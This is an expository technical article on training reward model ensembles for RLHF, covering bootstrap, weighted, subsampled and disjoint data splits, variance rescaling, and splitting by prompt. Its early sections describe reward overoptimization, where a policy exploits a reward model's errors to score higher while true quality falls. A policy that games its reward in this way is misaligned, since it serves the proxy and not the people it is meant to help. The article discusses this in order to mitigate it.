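# Bootstrapped and disjoint preference-data splits for training reward model ensembles

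## Reward models, ensembles and the choice of what each member sees

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores an output, usually text, by how much people would like it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model, called the policy, writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training pushes the policy towards responses that score higher. A reward model ensemble is a group of reward models whose scores a developer compares or combines. The developer has to decide whether to train each member on all the available data or on a different portion of it.

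Some tasks need no reward model because a program can check the answer, as with a maths problem or code that has tests. For these, *What Broke & Why* (2026), a handbook on this kind of training, recommends using the program, which returns the same score every time and takes almost no compute. Learned reward models are still used for open-ended helpfulness, which has no such checker.

### From comparisons to scores

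The training data are preference comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, two responses, and a label marking which response someone preferred. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) brought the method to deep neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of Atari games and simulated robots, and found that in some domains people could compare two clips more easily than they could score either one.

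A formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, connects comparisons to scores. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of two gives 0.88. Christiano and colleagues liken this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings estimates the chance that one player beats the other. Training then adjusts the reward model to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. When the annotator preferred A, the loss is −log σ(r(A) − r(B)), which is 0.13 if the model scores A two points above B and 2.13 if it scores A two points below.

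The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score changes neither the predictions nor the loss. Two ensemble members can therefore agree on every comparison and still give the same response very different scores. To address this, *RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of methods for measuring a reward model's uncertainty, uses a training term that pulls scores towards zero. Christiano and colleagues normalized each member's scores before averaging them.

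Developers rarely train a language reward model from scratch. The usual method, described in Nathan Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), starts with a pretrained backbone, which is a language model already trained on a large body of text. The developer adds a reward head, a small linear layer that turns the backbone's last internal representation of the prompt and response into one number, and then trains the model on the comparisons, usually for a single pass through the data to avoid overfitting. If the backbone's representation has 2,048 entries, the head has 2,049 parameters. These start at random values, while the backbone's millions or billions of parameters start at their pretrained values. Reward models built from the same backbone therefore differ only in their heads when training begins.

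### Overoptimization and the case for several models

A reward model only approximates what people want, and a policy can exploit the difference. In best-of-n sampling, for example, the policy writes n responses to one prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. When n is 4, that response is probably decent, but as n grows into the thousands, it is increasingly likely to be one that the reward model overrates.

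Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human labels would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they used 90% of these to train smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. As they optimized harder against a small model, its own score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell. For best-of-n, the gold score followed the curve d(α − βd), where α and β depend on the reward model and d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far selection has moved the responses from the policy's usual output. Overoptimization begins at the curve's peak, d = α/(2β), beyond which further optimization against the learned reward lowers the true quality.

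Good accuracy on held-out comparisons is only limited evidence that a reward model will stay reliable during optimization. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) notes that the model must be reliable in the parts of the output space that optimization will move toward, which the existing labels may cover thinly. A single reward model does not help identify those parts, because it returns only one number per response. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* that this number carries no measure of uncertainty.

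An ensemble is the common remedy. Separately trained members should give similar scores when the training data make clear which response is better, but when the data don't, the members generalize differently and their scores diverge. Developers treat this disagreement as a warning of error. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tried three ways of combining five members' scores into one reward: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. With a quarter of the training labels deliberately wrong, best-of-n sampling still overoptimized the mean, but not the minimum or the variance-penalized score.

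A toy simulation shows how much accurate uncertainty estimates can help. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) simulated a choice among three options in which the estimated reward of the worst option was very noisy. A policy that used the estimates without adjustment did worse than choosing at random in 39% of trials, compared with 0.15% for a policy that discounted noisy estimates. But the simulation supplied the correct variances. A real ensemble has to estimate them from the differences among its members, and the members can all make the same error.

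Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, make that last point exact. Write a member's error on a response as c + u, where c is the part that all members share and u is the part peculiar to that member. Measure disagreement as the average squared distance of the members' scores from their mean. With J members, and with all these parts independent of one another,

variance of the mean score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

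expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J.

Suppose an ensemble has five members, each with the same shared error c and its own independent error u. If Var(c) = 1 and Var(u) = 0.5, the mean score's error has variance 1.1 and the expected disagreement is 0.4. Raising Var(c) to 4 increases the error variance to 4.1 but leaves the disagreement at 0.4. Afrin and Shihab prove that the members' scores alone are not enough to recover the shared error without an outside reference or extra assumptions.

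The choice of training data affects which errors fall under c and which under u. Suppose a dataset contains only a few comparisons about cooking, and by chance the annotators preferred the longer response in most of them. If every member trains on the whole dataset, they may all learn to overrate long recipes and so agree with each other. If the members train on different portions, some will learn this chance pattern and others will not, so their scores for a long recipe will spread out. Splitting cannot remove faults that run through the whole dataset, such as annotators favouring length on every subject, or faults in the shared backbone.

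### Missing data and noisy labels

A preference can be hard to predict because of epistemic or aleatoric uncertainty, the standard terms that Gleave and Irving (2022) use in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the process that generates the data, which in preference data is mostly label noise, and more data would not reduce it.

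As an example of the first, suppose a reward model trained only on comparisons of Reddit post summaries has to rank two summaries of a news article. If it ranks them badly because it has never seen news articles, training it on comparisons of news summaries would fix the problem.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measured label noise by having ten people judge pairs of responses twice, three days apart. They favoured the same response both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons, and in 17 of the 29 where their first preference had been slight. More comparisons would not let a model predict which response such a person will favour next time. Annotators also disagree with each other. Coste and colleagues put typical agreement at 60–75%, which is why they corrupted a quarter of their labels, while *TaP* (2025), a later framework for generating preference data, reports close to 80%. Better procedures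 reduce label noise only up to a point, since some preferences are, in the words of *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), "inherently ill-defined or non-universal".

A good ensemble should respond differently to divided preferences than to missing data. If people split evenly over a certain kind of pair and the training data contain many such pairs, every member should predict a probability near 0.5. The members are then uncertain about the label but agree with one another. They should disagree only where data are missing.

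In practice, label noise also affects ensemble disagreement. Because a reward model trains on a finite number of labels, several wrong ones in a sparsely covered area distort its scores there. This error counts as epistemic because more labels would average it out. But when all members train on the same labels, the wrong ones distort their scores in the same way, so the ensemble may show no disagreement there.

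### The bootstrap

Collecting the preference dataset twenty times, with different annotators judging different pairs, would show how much the reward model varies, but nobody can afford to do that. Efron (1979), in *Bootstrap Methods*, proposed a way to estimate this kind of variation from a single sample. The method treats the observed sample as if it were the whole population and draws many new samples of the same size from it with replacement, so that some items appear several times and others not at all. It then recomputes the quantity of interest on each new sample and uses the spread of the results to estimate how much that quantity would vary across real samples.

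Diaconis and Efron (1983), in *Computer-Intensive Methods in Statistics*, report that the average grades and average admission-test scores of entering classes at 15 American law schools had a correlation of 0.776. To estimate how accurate this figure was, they drew 1,000 bootstrap samples of 15 schools each. The correlation fell between 0.654 and 0.908 in 68% of the samples, which suggests a typical error of about 0.13.

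Their other example, a contour map of rain acidity based on 2,000 measurements at nine weather stations, is closer to a reward model. Five maps redrawn from bootstrap samples differ visibly from the original, and some corridors of low acidity on the original become islands on the others. A contour deserves more trust if it stays in the same place on all the maps. A bootstrap ensemble applies the same reasoning to preferences by resampling comparisons instead of rain measurements and training a reward model on each sample instead of drawing a map.

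Reward model ensembles differ from Diaconis and Efron's bootstrap in two ways. Diaconis and Efron used 1,000 resamples, whereas reward model ensembles typically have between three and ten members. Hahami and colleagues calculate that with five members the estimate of the variance has a relative error of about 71%, so the measured disagreement on any single response is rough. Also, a correlation depends only on the sample, but much of what determines a reward model's scores comes from the pretraining of its backbone, which resampling the comparisons does not vary.

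### Three designs

The simplest design trains every member on all the data and varies only the random seed. Coste and colleagues did this, using the seed to set the reward head's starting values and the order of the training items. They rejected smaller training sets, arguing that less data means higher validation loss and poorer performance. Seeds alone do produce some spread in scores. Banerjee and colleagues trained ten reward models identically on one dataset and got widely varying scores for a single answer to the question of who created Superman. Raw scores can exaggerate such differences because each model's zero point is arbitrary.

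A second design gives each member its own resample, so the members' datasets overlap but differ. Christiano and colleagues did this in 2017, drawing for each member as many comparisons as the dataset held, with replacement. They used the members' disagreement to choose which clips to show people next, and reported that choosing clips this way made performance worse in some tasks. More recently, *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) uses three bootstrap-trained reward models, each built on the 1.7-billion-parameter version of the open language model Qwen3. Gleave and Irving used a variant that randomly gives each comparison a weight of 2 or 0 for each member.

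In a disjoint split, the developer divides the comparisons into as many parts as there are members, so no two members share a comparison. With 50,000 comparisons and five members, each member trains on 10,000. This makes the members more independent, since a mislabelled comparison can directly mislead only one of them. This independence is also useful in theoretical work. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026), for instance, associates each model in its ensemble with a subset of the data, treats the resulting rewards as independent estimates of the true reward, and optimizes the lowest of them.

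The choice between these designs depends on how much useful disagreement varying the data adds beyond what different seeds provide, and on how much accuracy each member loses by seeing less data. Disagreement is useful if it is larger where the ensemble's prediction is wrong. Gleave and Irving found that disagreement was only weakly related to error in their bootstrap ensemble, and suspected that members fine-tuned from one backbone stay too similar. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on more comparisons reached higher gold scores and suffered less from overoptimization, so giving each member less data can worsen the problem the ensemble is meant to reduce. The two effects are hard to separate because a member trained on a fifth of the data is noisier, and the noise adds disagreement even on responses that a model trained on all the data would have scored correctly.

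## How to draw a different dataset for each member

The developer can resample the comparisons, give them random weights, or divide them among the members. The choice affects how much noisier each member becomes and how much its data differ from the other members' data. The simplest versions treat each comparison as one unit, so its prompt, two responses and label always stay together.

### Sampling with replacement

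To draw an ordinary bootstrap sample for one member, the developer picks n comparisons at random, with replacement, from the full set of n. The developer then repeats this for each of the other members, using new random numbers each time.

A given comparison escapes a single pick with probability 1 − 1/n, so it escapes all n picks with probability

(1 − 1/n)^n ≈ 1/e ≈ 0.368.

A bootstrap sample, made by drawing n times with replacement from n comparisons, contains about 63.2% of them on average. If n is 10,000, the number of distinct comparisons averages 6,321 with a standard deviation of about 31, so a count of 6,100 would suggest a bug. About 37% of the original comparisons appear exactly once, 18% twice, and 8% three times or more.

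Even a single training pass through a bootstrap sample shows the member about a quarter of the original comparisons at least twice, which adds to the risk of overfitting. The copies cause a worse problem if the developer resamples first and then sets aside a tenth of the result for validation. Each validation item then has about a 59% chance (1 − e^(−0.9)) of also appearing in the training part, which inflates the validation accuracy.

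### Weights in place of copies

The developer can avoid copies by keeping one record of each comparison and attaching a weight to it. Let A_i be the response that the annotator preferred in comparison i, B_i the other response, and w_ik the weight of that comparison for member k. The member then minimizes a weighted Bradley–Terry loss:

L_k = (1/n) Σ_i w_ik × [−log σ(r_k(A_i) − r_k(B_i))].

A weight of 2 counts the comparison twice, and a weight of 0 removes it. For example, scoring the preferred response two points too low gives a loss of 2.13, which becomes 4.26 with weight 2 and zero with weight 0. The gradient, which sets the direction and size of each training step, scales by the same factor. The weight must multiply the loss, not the score difference inside σ, because that would change how strong a preference the score difference implies.

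The simplest weights are the 2s and 0s that Gleave and Irving used. A separate coin toss for each comparison and member decides which weight applies. Owen and Eckles (2011) describe this double-or-nothing bootstrap in *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order*. All the non-zero weights are equal, so each member in effect trains on a random half of the data. Eckles and Kaptein (2014), in *Thompson sampling with the online bootstrap*, also call the method online half-sampling. They point out that weights of 1 and 0 would work equally well for most estimators, because only the relative weights matter.

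The overall scale of the weights can affect reward model training. Halving every weight halves the gradient, which under plain gradient descent acts like a lower learning rate. It also doubles the relative influence of any extra term that pulls scores towards zero. The code should divide a batch's loss by the number of comparisons in it, not by the sum of their weights, because in a small batch that sum can be zero. With double-or-nothing weights and batches of eight, this happens in one batch out of 256 on average.

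Poisson weights imitate the ordinary bootstrap more closely. When the developer makes n picks with replacement from n comparisons, the number of copies of any one comparison follows a binomial distribution with n trials and success probability 1/n. For large n this is almost a Poisson distribution with mean 1, which is why *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) treats such a weight as the number of copies of an item in a hypothetical dataset. Each comparison independently gets weight 0 or 1 with probability 0.368 each, weight 2 with probability 0.184, and so on. The weights no longer add up to exactly n, but with 10,000 comparisons the total has a standard deviation of only 100, and the developer can draw each weight without knowing the others. Owen and Eckles prefer independent weights for large datasets spread over many machines, since making exactly n picks would require the machines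 to coordinate.

Double-or-nothing and Poisson weights both exclude many comparisons from each member's training data, but exponential weights keep them all. The developer draws each weight from an exponential distribution with mean 1, whose values are always positive. Dividing the weights by their average gives the Dirichlet weights used in the Bayesian bootstrap. About 10% of the comparisons get a weight below 0.1 and about 5% get one above 3, so some count more than thirty times as much as others.

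Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, chose Dirichlet weights for their neural networks. They hypothesize that a network captures the training data better if it sees every item, though their theorems also hold for ordinary bootstrap counts. The difference should matter most for rare subjects. If only three comparisons in a dataset concern tax law, double-or-nothing weights leave a member with none of them one time in eight. However, Dirichlet weights take more compute, because every member has to process every comparison, whereas a double-or-nothing member can skip half.

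### Why the weights must stay fixed

The developer should draw the weights once, whatever their distribution, and keep them for every epoch (pass through the data). Gleave and Irving drew theirs in the first epoch and reused them in later ones. In *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (2016), Osband, Blundell and colleagues stored the weights with each training item in a system that learned to play Atari games.

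Suppose instead that training lasts three epochs and the code draws new double-or-nothing weights for each epoch. Each member then never trains on about one comparison in eight, instead of one in two. A comparison's average weight over the three epochs has a third of the variance of a weight drawn once and kept. With more epochs, every member approaches training on the same full dataset, and the weights add only the kind of noise that a different data order already provides.

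Even when training lasts one epoch, the developer needs a record of each comparison's weight for each member to know which comparisons that member has not seen. The developer can easily compute each weight from a random seed that combines the comparison's identifier with the member's number, so that the code reproduces the same weight after a restart or a reshuffle.

### Subsamples and disjoint splits

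A subsample contains no repeats. To draw a 90% subsample, the developer shuffles the comparisons, keeps the first 90%, and shuffles again for the next member. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (Houliston, Pace and colleagues, 2024) trained five reward models this way, using 90% splits of a dialogue dataset with 160,800 comparisons. A 50% subsample is almost the same as a double-or-nothing draw, except that it contains exactly half the comparisons instead of half on average.

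For a disjoint split, the developer shuffles the comparisons once and then cuts the list into parts. If the file is ordered by date or source, cutting it without shuffling would give the members different kinds of data. Going from five members to ten in a disjoint split halves each member's dataset, whereas a developer can add members to a bootstrap ensemble without taking data from the existing ones.

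### Validation on comparisons a member never saw

A comparison with weight 0 for a member has no effect on that member's training, so the developer can use it to test the member. Statisticians call such comparisons out-of-bag. A bootstrap of 10,000 comparisons leaves about 3,680 out-of-bag for each member, enough to measure an accuracy near 70% with a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points. This test doesn't require withholding any labels from the ensemble as a whole. The developer can also use out-of-bag comparisons to decide when to stop training, but the accuracy measured on them will then be slightly too high. An out-of-bag comparison may also share its prompt with one that the member trained on, which makes the test easier than one on new prompts.

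Testing several members at once is harder because, for each comparison, the developer can average the predictions of only those members that did not train on it. Measuring disagreement requires at least two such members. With five members, about 61% of comparisons are new to at least two members under the bootstrap, 81% under double-or-nothing weights and only 8% under independent 90% subsamples. In a disjoint split, every comparison is new to exactly four of the five members.

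No scheme leaves many comparisons unseen by all five members. Five bootstrap samples would leave out about 67 of the 10,000, and a disjoint split would leave out none. A developer who wants to measure the accuracy or disagreement of the complete ensemble therefore needs a separate test set, set aside before drawing any member's data.

### An example with 10,000 comparisons and five members

When the developer draws the members' datasets independently, the chance that two given members both have a comparison is the square of the chance that one has it. For the bootstrap this is 0.632² ≈ 0.40, or about 4,000 shared comparisons. *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) gives the same figures, 0.63 and 0.4, for a method that resamples people and test items independently, so that a person–item pair is kept only if both the person and the item are drawn. The chance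 that two members share a comparison is 0.5² = 0.25 for double-or-nothing weights, 0.9² = 0.81 for 90% subsamples, and zero for a disjoint split.

| Scheme | Distinct comparisons per member | Shared by two given members | Unseen by a given member | Variance among members ÷ sampling variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap, or Poisson(1) weights | 6,320 | 4,000 | 3,680 | 1 |
| Double-or-nothing | 5,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 1 |
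| Exponential or Dirichlet weights | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 | 1 |
| Independent 90% subsamples | 9,000 | 8,100 | 1,000 | 0.11 |
| Disjoint split | 2,000 | 0 | 8,000 | 5 |

The counts are useful for checking an existing ensemble. If two members' bootstrap samples share all 6,320 distinct comparisons instead of about 4,000, the code probably used the same random seed for both draws. The comparisons that no member receives are also worth counting. With five double-or-nothing members, the expected number is 10,000/32, or about 312, so the ensemble leaves about 3% of its labels unused.

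### How much spread each scheme should produce

The last column of the table compares the spread among members with the sampling variance, which is how much a model trained on all the data would vary if the developer could collect the whole dataset repeatedly. Nobody can calculate this exactly for a reward model, but the calculation is simple for an ordinary average, which gives a baseline.

Take n numbers x_1, …, x_n with average x̄ and variance s². The sampling variance of their average is s²/n. A member with random weights computes a weighted average instead. If the weights have mean 1 and n is large, its distance from x̄ is close to

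(1/n) Σ_i (w_i − 1)(x_i − x̄).

When the weights are independent with variance τ², this distance has variance τ²s²/n, which is τ² times the sampling variance. A double-or-nothing weight is always exactly 1 away from its mean, so τ² = 1. Poisson and exponential weights with mean 1 also have variance 1, and the number of copies in an ordinary bootstrap has variance 1 − 1/n. All four methods therefore match the sampling variance, apart from a negligible correction. Two members share every comparison under exponential weights but only a quarter of them under double-or-nothing weights, yet both methods should produce equal variation, so counting shared comparisons can be a misleading way to judge how much members vary.

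In *Bootstrap consistency for general double/debiased machine learning estimators*, Lin and Han (2026) give the factor for weights on any scale as the variance of the weights divided by their squared mean. Weights that are 0 or 1 with equal probability have variance 1/4 and mean 1/2, so their ratio is also 1. Bootstrapping a bootstrap sample gives a ratio of 2.

Subsamples need a different formula because they contain no repeats. The average of m items drawn from n without replacement has variance (s²/m)(1 − m/n) around x̄. The second factor shrinks towards zero as m approaches n, since a subsample that contains nearly everything cannot stray far from the full average. Dividing by s²/n gives a ratio of

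(n − m)/m.

When m of 10,000 comparisons are drawn without replacement, the variance of each comparison's weight, scaled to average 1, is (10,000 − m)/m. This is 0.11 for m = 9,000 and 1 for m = 5,000, the same as for double-or-nothing weights. *Observations on Bagging* (Buja and Stuetzle, 2006) shows a matching rule for bagging, which means averaging the predictions of models trained on resamples. Drawing a fraction a of the dataset without replacement has nearly the same effect as drawing a/(1 − a) times the dataset's size with replacement. A 90% subsample therefore behaves like a bootstrap sample of 90,000 picks from 10,000 comparisons, in which almost every comparison appears and the counts even out.

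In a disjoint split, each of the five members averages its own 2,000 items, so each average has variance s²/2,000. Because the parts are independent, the expected variance among the members is also s²/2,000, five times the sampling variance of s²/10,000. Five independent 20% subsamples would give a ratio of only (10,000 − 2,000)/2,000 = 4, because they overlap. For all these ratios, the variance among the five members is the sum of squared distances from their mean divided by four. Dividing by five would lower every ratio by a fifth.

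### Rescaling the disagreement

The developer can use the ratios to put variances from different ensembles on one scale, multiplying the variance from 90% subsamples by nine and dividing the variance from a five-way disjoint split by five. Bootstrap and double-or-nothing variances need no change.

The factor of nine has long been part of the delete-d jackknife, which estimates variance by leaving out d items at a time. Juergens (2025), in *Jackknife Variance Estimation for Hájek-Dominated Generalized U-Statistics*, gives it as (n − d)/d, where n is the size of the dataset, and proves that the corrected estimate works for a broad class of statistics in which the separate effects of individual items outweigh their interactions. The proof assumes that the omitted share shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows, so it doesn't cover a constant 10%, although the factor is exact for a plain average.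 For small resamples drawn with replacement, *Hyperparameter Selection for Subsampling Bootstraps* (2020) multiplies the variance by the resample's size divided by the dataset's. This correction requires knowing how fast the estimate improves with more data.

Without rescaling, the same uncertainty produces different amounts of disagreement under each scheme. Suppose the reward for some response has a sampling variance of 0.04, or a standard deviation of 0.2. The members' scores would have a typical standard deviation of 0.2 under the bootstrap, 0.07 with 90% subsamples and 0.45 with a disjoint split. A developer who flags every response with a standard deviation above 0.3 would usually flag this one only in the disjoint ensemble, even though the labels are the same. A developer who subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean score would need a multiple nine times as large for 90%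 subsamples as for the bootstrap, and a fifth as large for the disjoint split. Multiplying every variance by the same constant does not change the order of the responses, so a developer who only ranks responses within one ensemble can skip the rescaling.

Because a reward model is not an average, the ratios are better treated as reference points than as predictions. Lin and Han mention that the bootstrap can fail even for estimators that become accurate and normally distributed as data accumulate, such as some that match each case to its nearest neighbours. Jain and Bates concede that their guarantees assume a correctly specified model with identifiable parameters, which is doubtful for deep networks. Small samples cause further errors. Toussaint and Freeman (2008), in *Sample size effects in multivariate fitting of correlated data*, simulated fits of five parameters to data with 25 components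 and found that both bootstrap and jackknife estimates of the parameters' variance were biased unless corrected for sample size.

The small number of members also limits precision. Owen and Eckles's formula gives a 71% error for five members, as Hahami and colleagues do, but it also includes the effect of the weights. Double-or-nothing weights are the most stable, but their advantage is negligible with 10,000 items. It could matter when few comparisons are relevant to a response. With ten relevant items and normally distributed data, the formula gives an error of roughly 62% for double-or-nothing weights and 93% for exponential weights.

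Seed variation makes the correction for 90% subsamples especially unreliable, because the factor of nine applies only to the variance that comes from the data. Suppose that different seeds contribute a variance of 0.05, the sampling variance is again 0.04, and the two add together. The subsampled members then have a variance of 0.05 + 0.0044, or about 0.054. Multiplying that by nine gives 0.49, more than five times the correct total of 0.09. The developer would first have to subtract the variance of an ensemble whose members differ only by seed. But the data account for just 8% of the observed variance, and with five members each of the two variance estimates has an error of about 71%, so the difference for any single response would be mostly noise. Averaging over many responses could recover the typical size of the data variation, but it would not show which responses have the most of it.

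## What to split by: comparisons, prompts or annotators

The calculations so far treated comparisons as independent, but many preference datasets contain several comparisons of the same texts. For InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, OpenAI had annotators rank four to nine responses to each prompt (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Ranking four responses gives six comparisons, and ranking nine gives 36. If an annotator mistakenly ranks the worst of four responses first, three of the six labels are wrong for the same reason.

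### Six comparisons per prompt

Suppose a dataset has 2,000 prompts with four ranked responses each, which gives six comparisons per prompt and 12,000 in total. If the developer draws a double-or-nothing weight separately for every comparison, a prompt is left out of an ensemble member's training data only when all six of its weights are 0. This happens with probability (1/2)^6, or 1.6%, so on average each member trains on half the comparisons but 98% of the prompts.

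Splitting the comparisons into disjoint parts still leaves many of the same prompts and responses in more than one part. If each prompt has six comparisons and the developer assigns each one at random to one of five parts, a given part receives at least one of a prompt's comparisons with probability 1 − (4/5)^6, or about 74%. About 98% of the responses in any part also appear in at least one other part.

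| Scheme | Prompts per member | Responses per member | Prompts shared by two given members | Members misled by one ranking mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double-or-nothing, single comparisons | 1,969 | 7,000 | 1,938 | 4.4 of 5 |
| Double-or-nothing, whole prompts | 1,000 | 4,000 | 500 | 2.5 of 5 |
| Five disjoint parts, single comparisons | 1,476 | 3,904 | 1,045 | 2.4 of 5 |
| Five disjoint parts, whole prompts | 400 | 1,600 | 0 | 1 of 5 |

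The last column gives the average number of members that train on at least one of the three wrong labels when an annotator ranks the worst response first. Drawing comparisons individually spreads such a mistake across more members, so they are more likely to agree on it.

Owen and Eckles worked out how far this lowers the variation for an ordinary average. Let σ_p² be the variance that comes from effects shared by all comparisons with the same prompt, and σ_e² the variance peculiar to each comparison. With N comparisons, the true sampling variance of the average is

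(ν σ_p² + σ_e²) / N,

where ν is the average number of comparisons that share a given comparison's prompt, counting the comparison itself. Resampling single comparisons produces a variance of only about (σ_p² + σ_e²)/N. In the example ν is 6, so if the two variances are equal, the variance among members is 3.5 times too small. To find ν for a real dataset, the developer squares each prompt's number of comparisons, adds the squares and divides by N. Equal numbers of prompts with four, five and so on up to nine responses would give a ν of about 25. In a Netflix dataset of 100 million film ratings, Owen and Eckles found a ν of 646 for raters and 56,200 for films.

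Out-of-bag tests also become less reliable. Under double-or-nothing weights on single comparisons, a comparison that a member did not train on has a 97% chance of sharing its prompt with one that it did. Sometimes the training data determine the answer, because a member that has learned to score A above B and B above C must score A above C. In the example, about one in six out-of-bag comparisons follows in this way from those the member trained on.

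Karpievitch, Hill and colleagues (2009), in *An Introspective Comparison of Random Forest-Based Classifiers*, observed the same problem in random forests, which are ensembles of decision trees, using repeated laboratory measurements of the same people. Bootstrapping single measurements classified new people about as accurately as bootstrapping whole people, but out-of-bag tests severely understated the error rate when single measurements were drawn. Drawing whole prompts may therefore improve the error estimates more than the accuracy of the combined prediction. However, their forests had 2,001 trees, and averaging so many hides differences that might matter in an ensemble of five reward models.

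### Drawing whole prompts

The remedy is to draw one weight w_pk for each prompt p and member k, and to apply it to all of that prompt's comparisons. With P prompts, the member's loss becomes

L_k = (1/P) Σ_p w_pk × (average loss over the comparisons of prompt p).

Averaging the loss within each prompt is common even for a single reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that without it, prompts with more responses dominate the loss. A prompt with nine responses would count six times as much as one with four. For a disjoint split, the developer shuffles the prompts and assigns each one, with all its comparisons, to a single ensemble member.

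Statisticians call this kind of resampling the cluster bootstrap. Field and Welsh (2007), in *Bootstrapping clustered data*, compared two models of clustered data and found that the cluster bootstrap gives consistent variance estimates under both, meaning that the estimates approach the true value as data accumulate. Resampling residuals instead was consistent under only one. In *The generalised bootstrap for clustered data*, Pang and Welsh show that random weights on clusters should have variance 1. The random weights described earlier already have variance 1, so the developer can apply them to prompts instead of comparisons without changing them.

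Some versions of the method also redraw the items within each chosen cluster. *Bootstrapping Clustered Data in R using lmeresampler* (2021) advises choosing the version that mimics how the data arose. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) notes that redrawing at both levels is more conservative. In the example above, it would overstate the variance of an average by about 12%. There is little reason to redraw items within rankings. An annotator's ranking of four responses determines all six pairwise labels, so leaving some out doesn't mimic any random step in data collection.

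Keeping prompts whole also helps with training. The InstructGPT researchers first shuffled all their comparisons into one dataset and found that the reward model overfitted in a single pass. They attributed this to repetition, since each of K responses to a prompt could take part in K − 1 training updates. When they processed all of a prompt's comparisons together, the overfitting stopped and validation accuracy improved considerably. *Command A* (2025), a report on a language model for businesses, similarly found that its reward models memorized so much that their performance collapsed on a second pass over the same data. A developer who draws whole prompts for each ensemble member can still cause overfitting by shuffling the comparisons across batches.

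Grouping also saves compute, because the model has to process each response only once. In the example, five members trained on disjoint sets of prompts process 8,000 responses in total. If the developer had split individual comparisons instead, the members would process about 19,500 responses to learn from the same 12,000 labels.

### Uneven parts and missing topics

Parts with equal numbers of prompts can contain different numbers of comparisons, though this is usually a minor problem. If the 2,000 prompts had four to nine responses in equal proportions, a part with 400 prompts would hold about 7,700 comparisons, with a standard deviation of about 185. Very large clusters are harder to handle, since a group of related prompts with a quarter of all comparisons cannot fit into a fifth of the data. The developer can limit the size of such groups, much as the InstructGPT researchers accepted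 at most 200 prompts per user. Placing the largest clusters first, each in the part with the fewest comparisons so far, also evens out the sizes.

Splitting by prompt causes a more serious problem for rare topics. Suppose only five of the 2,000 prompts, with 30 comparisons in total, concern tax law. In a five-way split of single comparisons, a given member would almost certainly train on some of them. If the developer splits whole prompts, the member gets none with probability (4/5)^5, or 33%. Double-or-nothing weights on prompts reduce this to 3%. Some of the resulting disagreement between members is useful, because five prompts are weak evidence about tax law however many comparisons they generate. But a member with no tax-law prompts can score tax-law responses only from its backbone and its training on other topics.

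Stratifying by source prevents accidental differences in the mix of data between ensemble members. The developer shuffles and divides the prompts from each source separately. If a source supplies 50 of the 2,000 prompts, an unstratified five-way split gives each member ten on average with a standard deviation of 2.8, so one member might get five and another fifteen. Stratification gives each member ten. The same procedure works for topics if the developer has labelled the prompts by topic.

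### Near-duplicates and the common test set

Two prompts can be almost identical without sharing an identifier. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, draws its prompts from seven datasets. Of the 4,275 prompts left after an initial filter, 712 were removed as exact duplicates and another 192 because they were close in meaning to other prompts, 21% in all. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) found one prompt template in as many as 81,196 of the chatbot conversations in WildChat.

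How much this matters depends on the dataset. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors compare two models' answers to their own prompts. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports that for any two well-sampled models on the site, over 99.9% of prompts had just one judgement. Drawing comparisons and drawing prompts would then be nearly the same. But this count relies on the site's question IDs and covers one pair of models at a time, whereas a reward model trains on comparisons from all pairs. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) compared the prompts' text instead and found high rates of duplication within and across months.

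The developer should therefore group near-duplicate prompts before drawing any member's data, and treat each group as one prompt. A simple start is to look for exact matches after removing differences in capitals and spacing, which takes little compute. Comparing shared word sequences or embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning, finds more near-duplicates. However, a loose threshold can merge unrelated prompts and create needlessly large groups. For example, two prompts may open with the same long instruction but ask for summaries of unrelated articles.

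The common test set should likewise consist of whole groups of prompts, so that no ensemble member trains on a test prompt. In *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026) removed 2,245 of the 24,806 comparisons (9%) intended for their final evaluation because the prompts also occurred in the training, validation or test data. Only 121 matched the training data. Most of the others matched prompts that a developer might use to tune the models, which can also inflate the final result. Two of their six sources were versions of the same dataset, UltraFeedback, so the search for duplicates has to cover all sources together, before any stratification.

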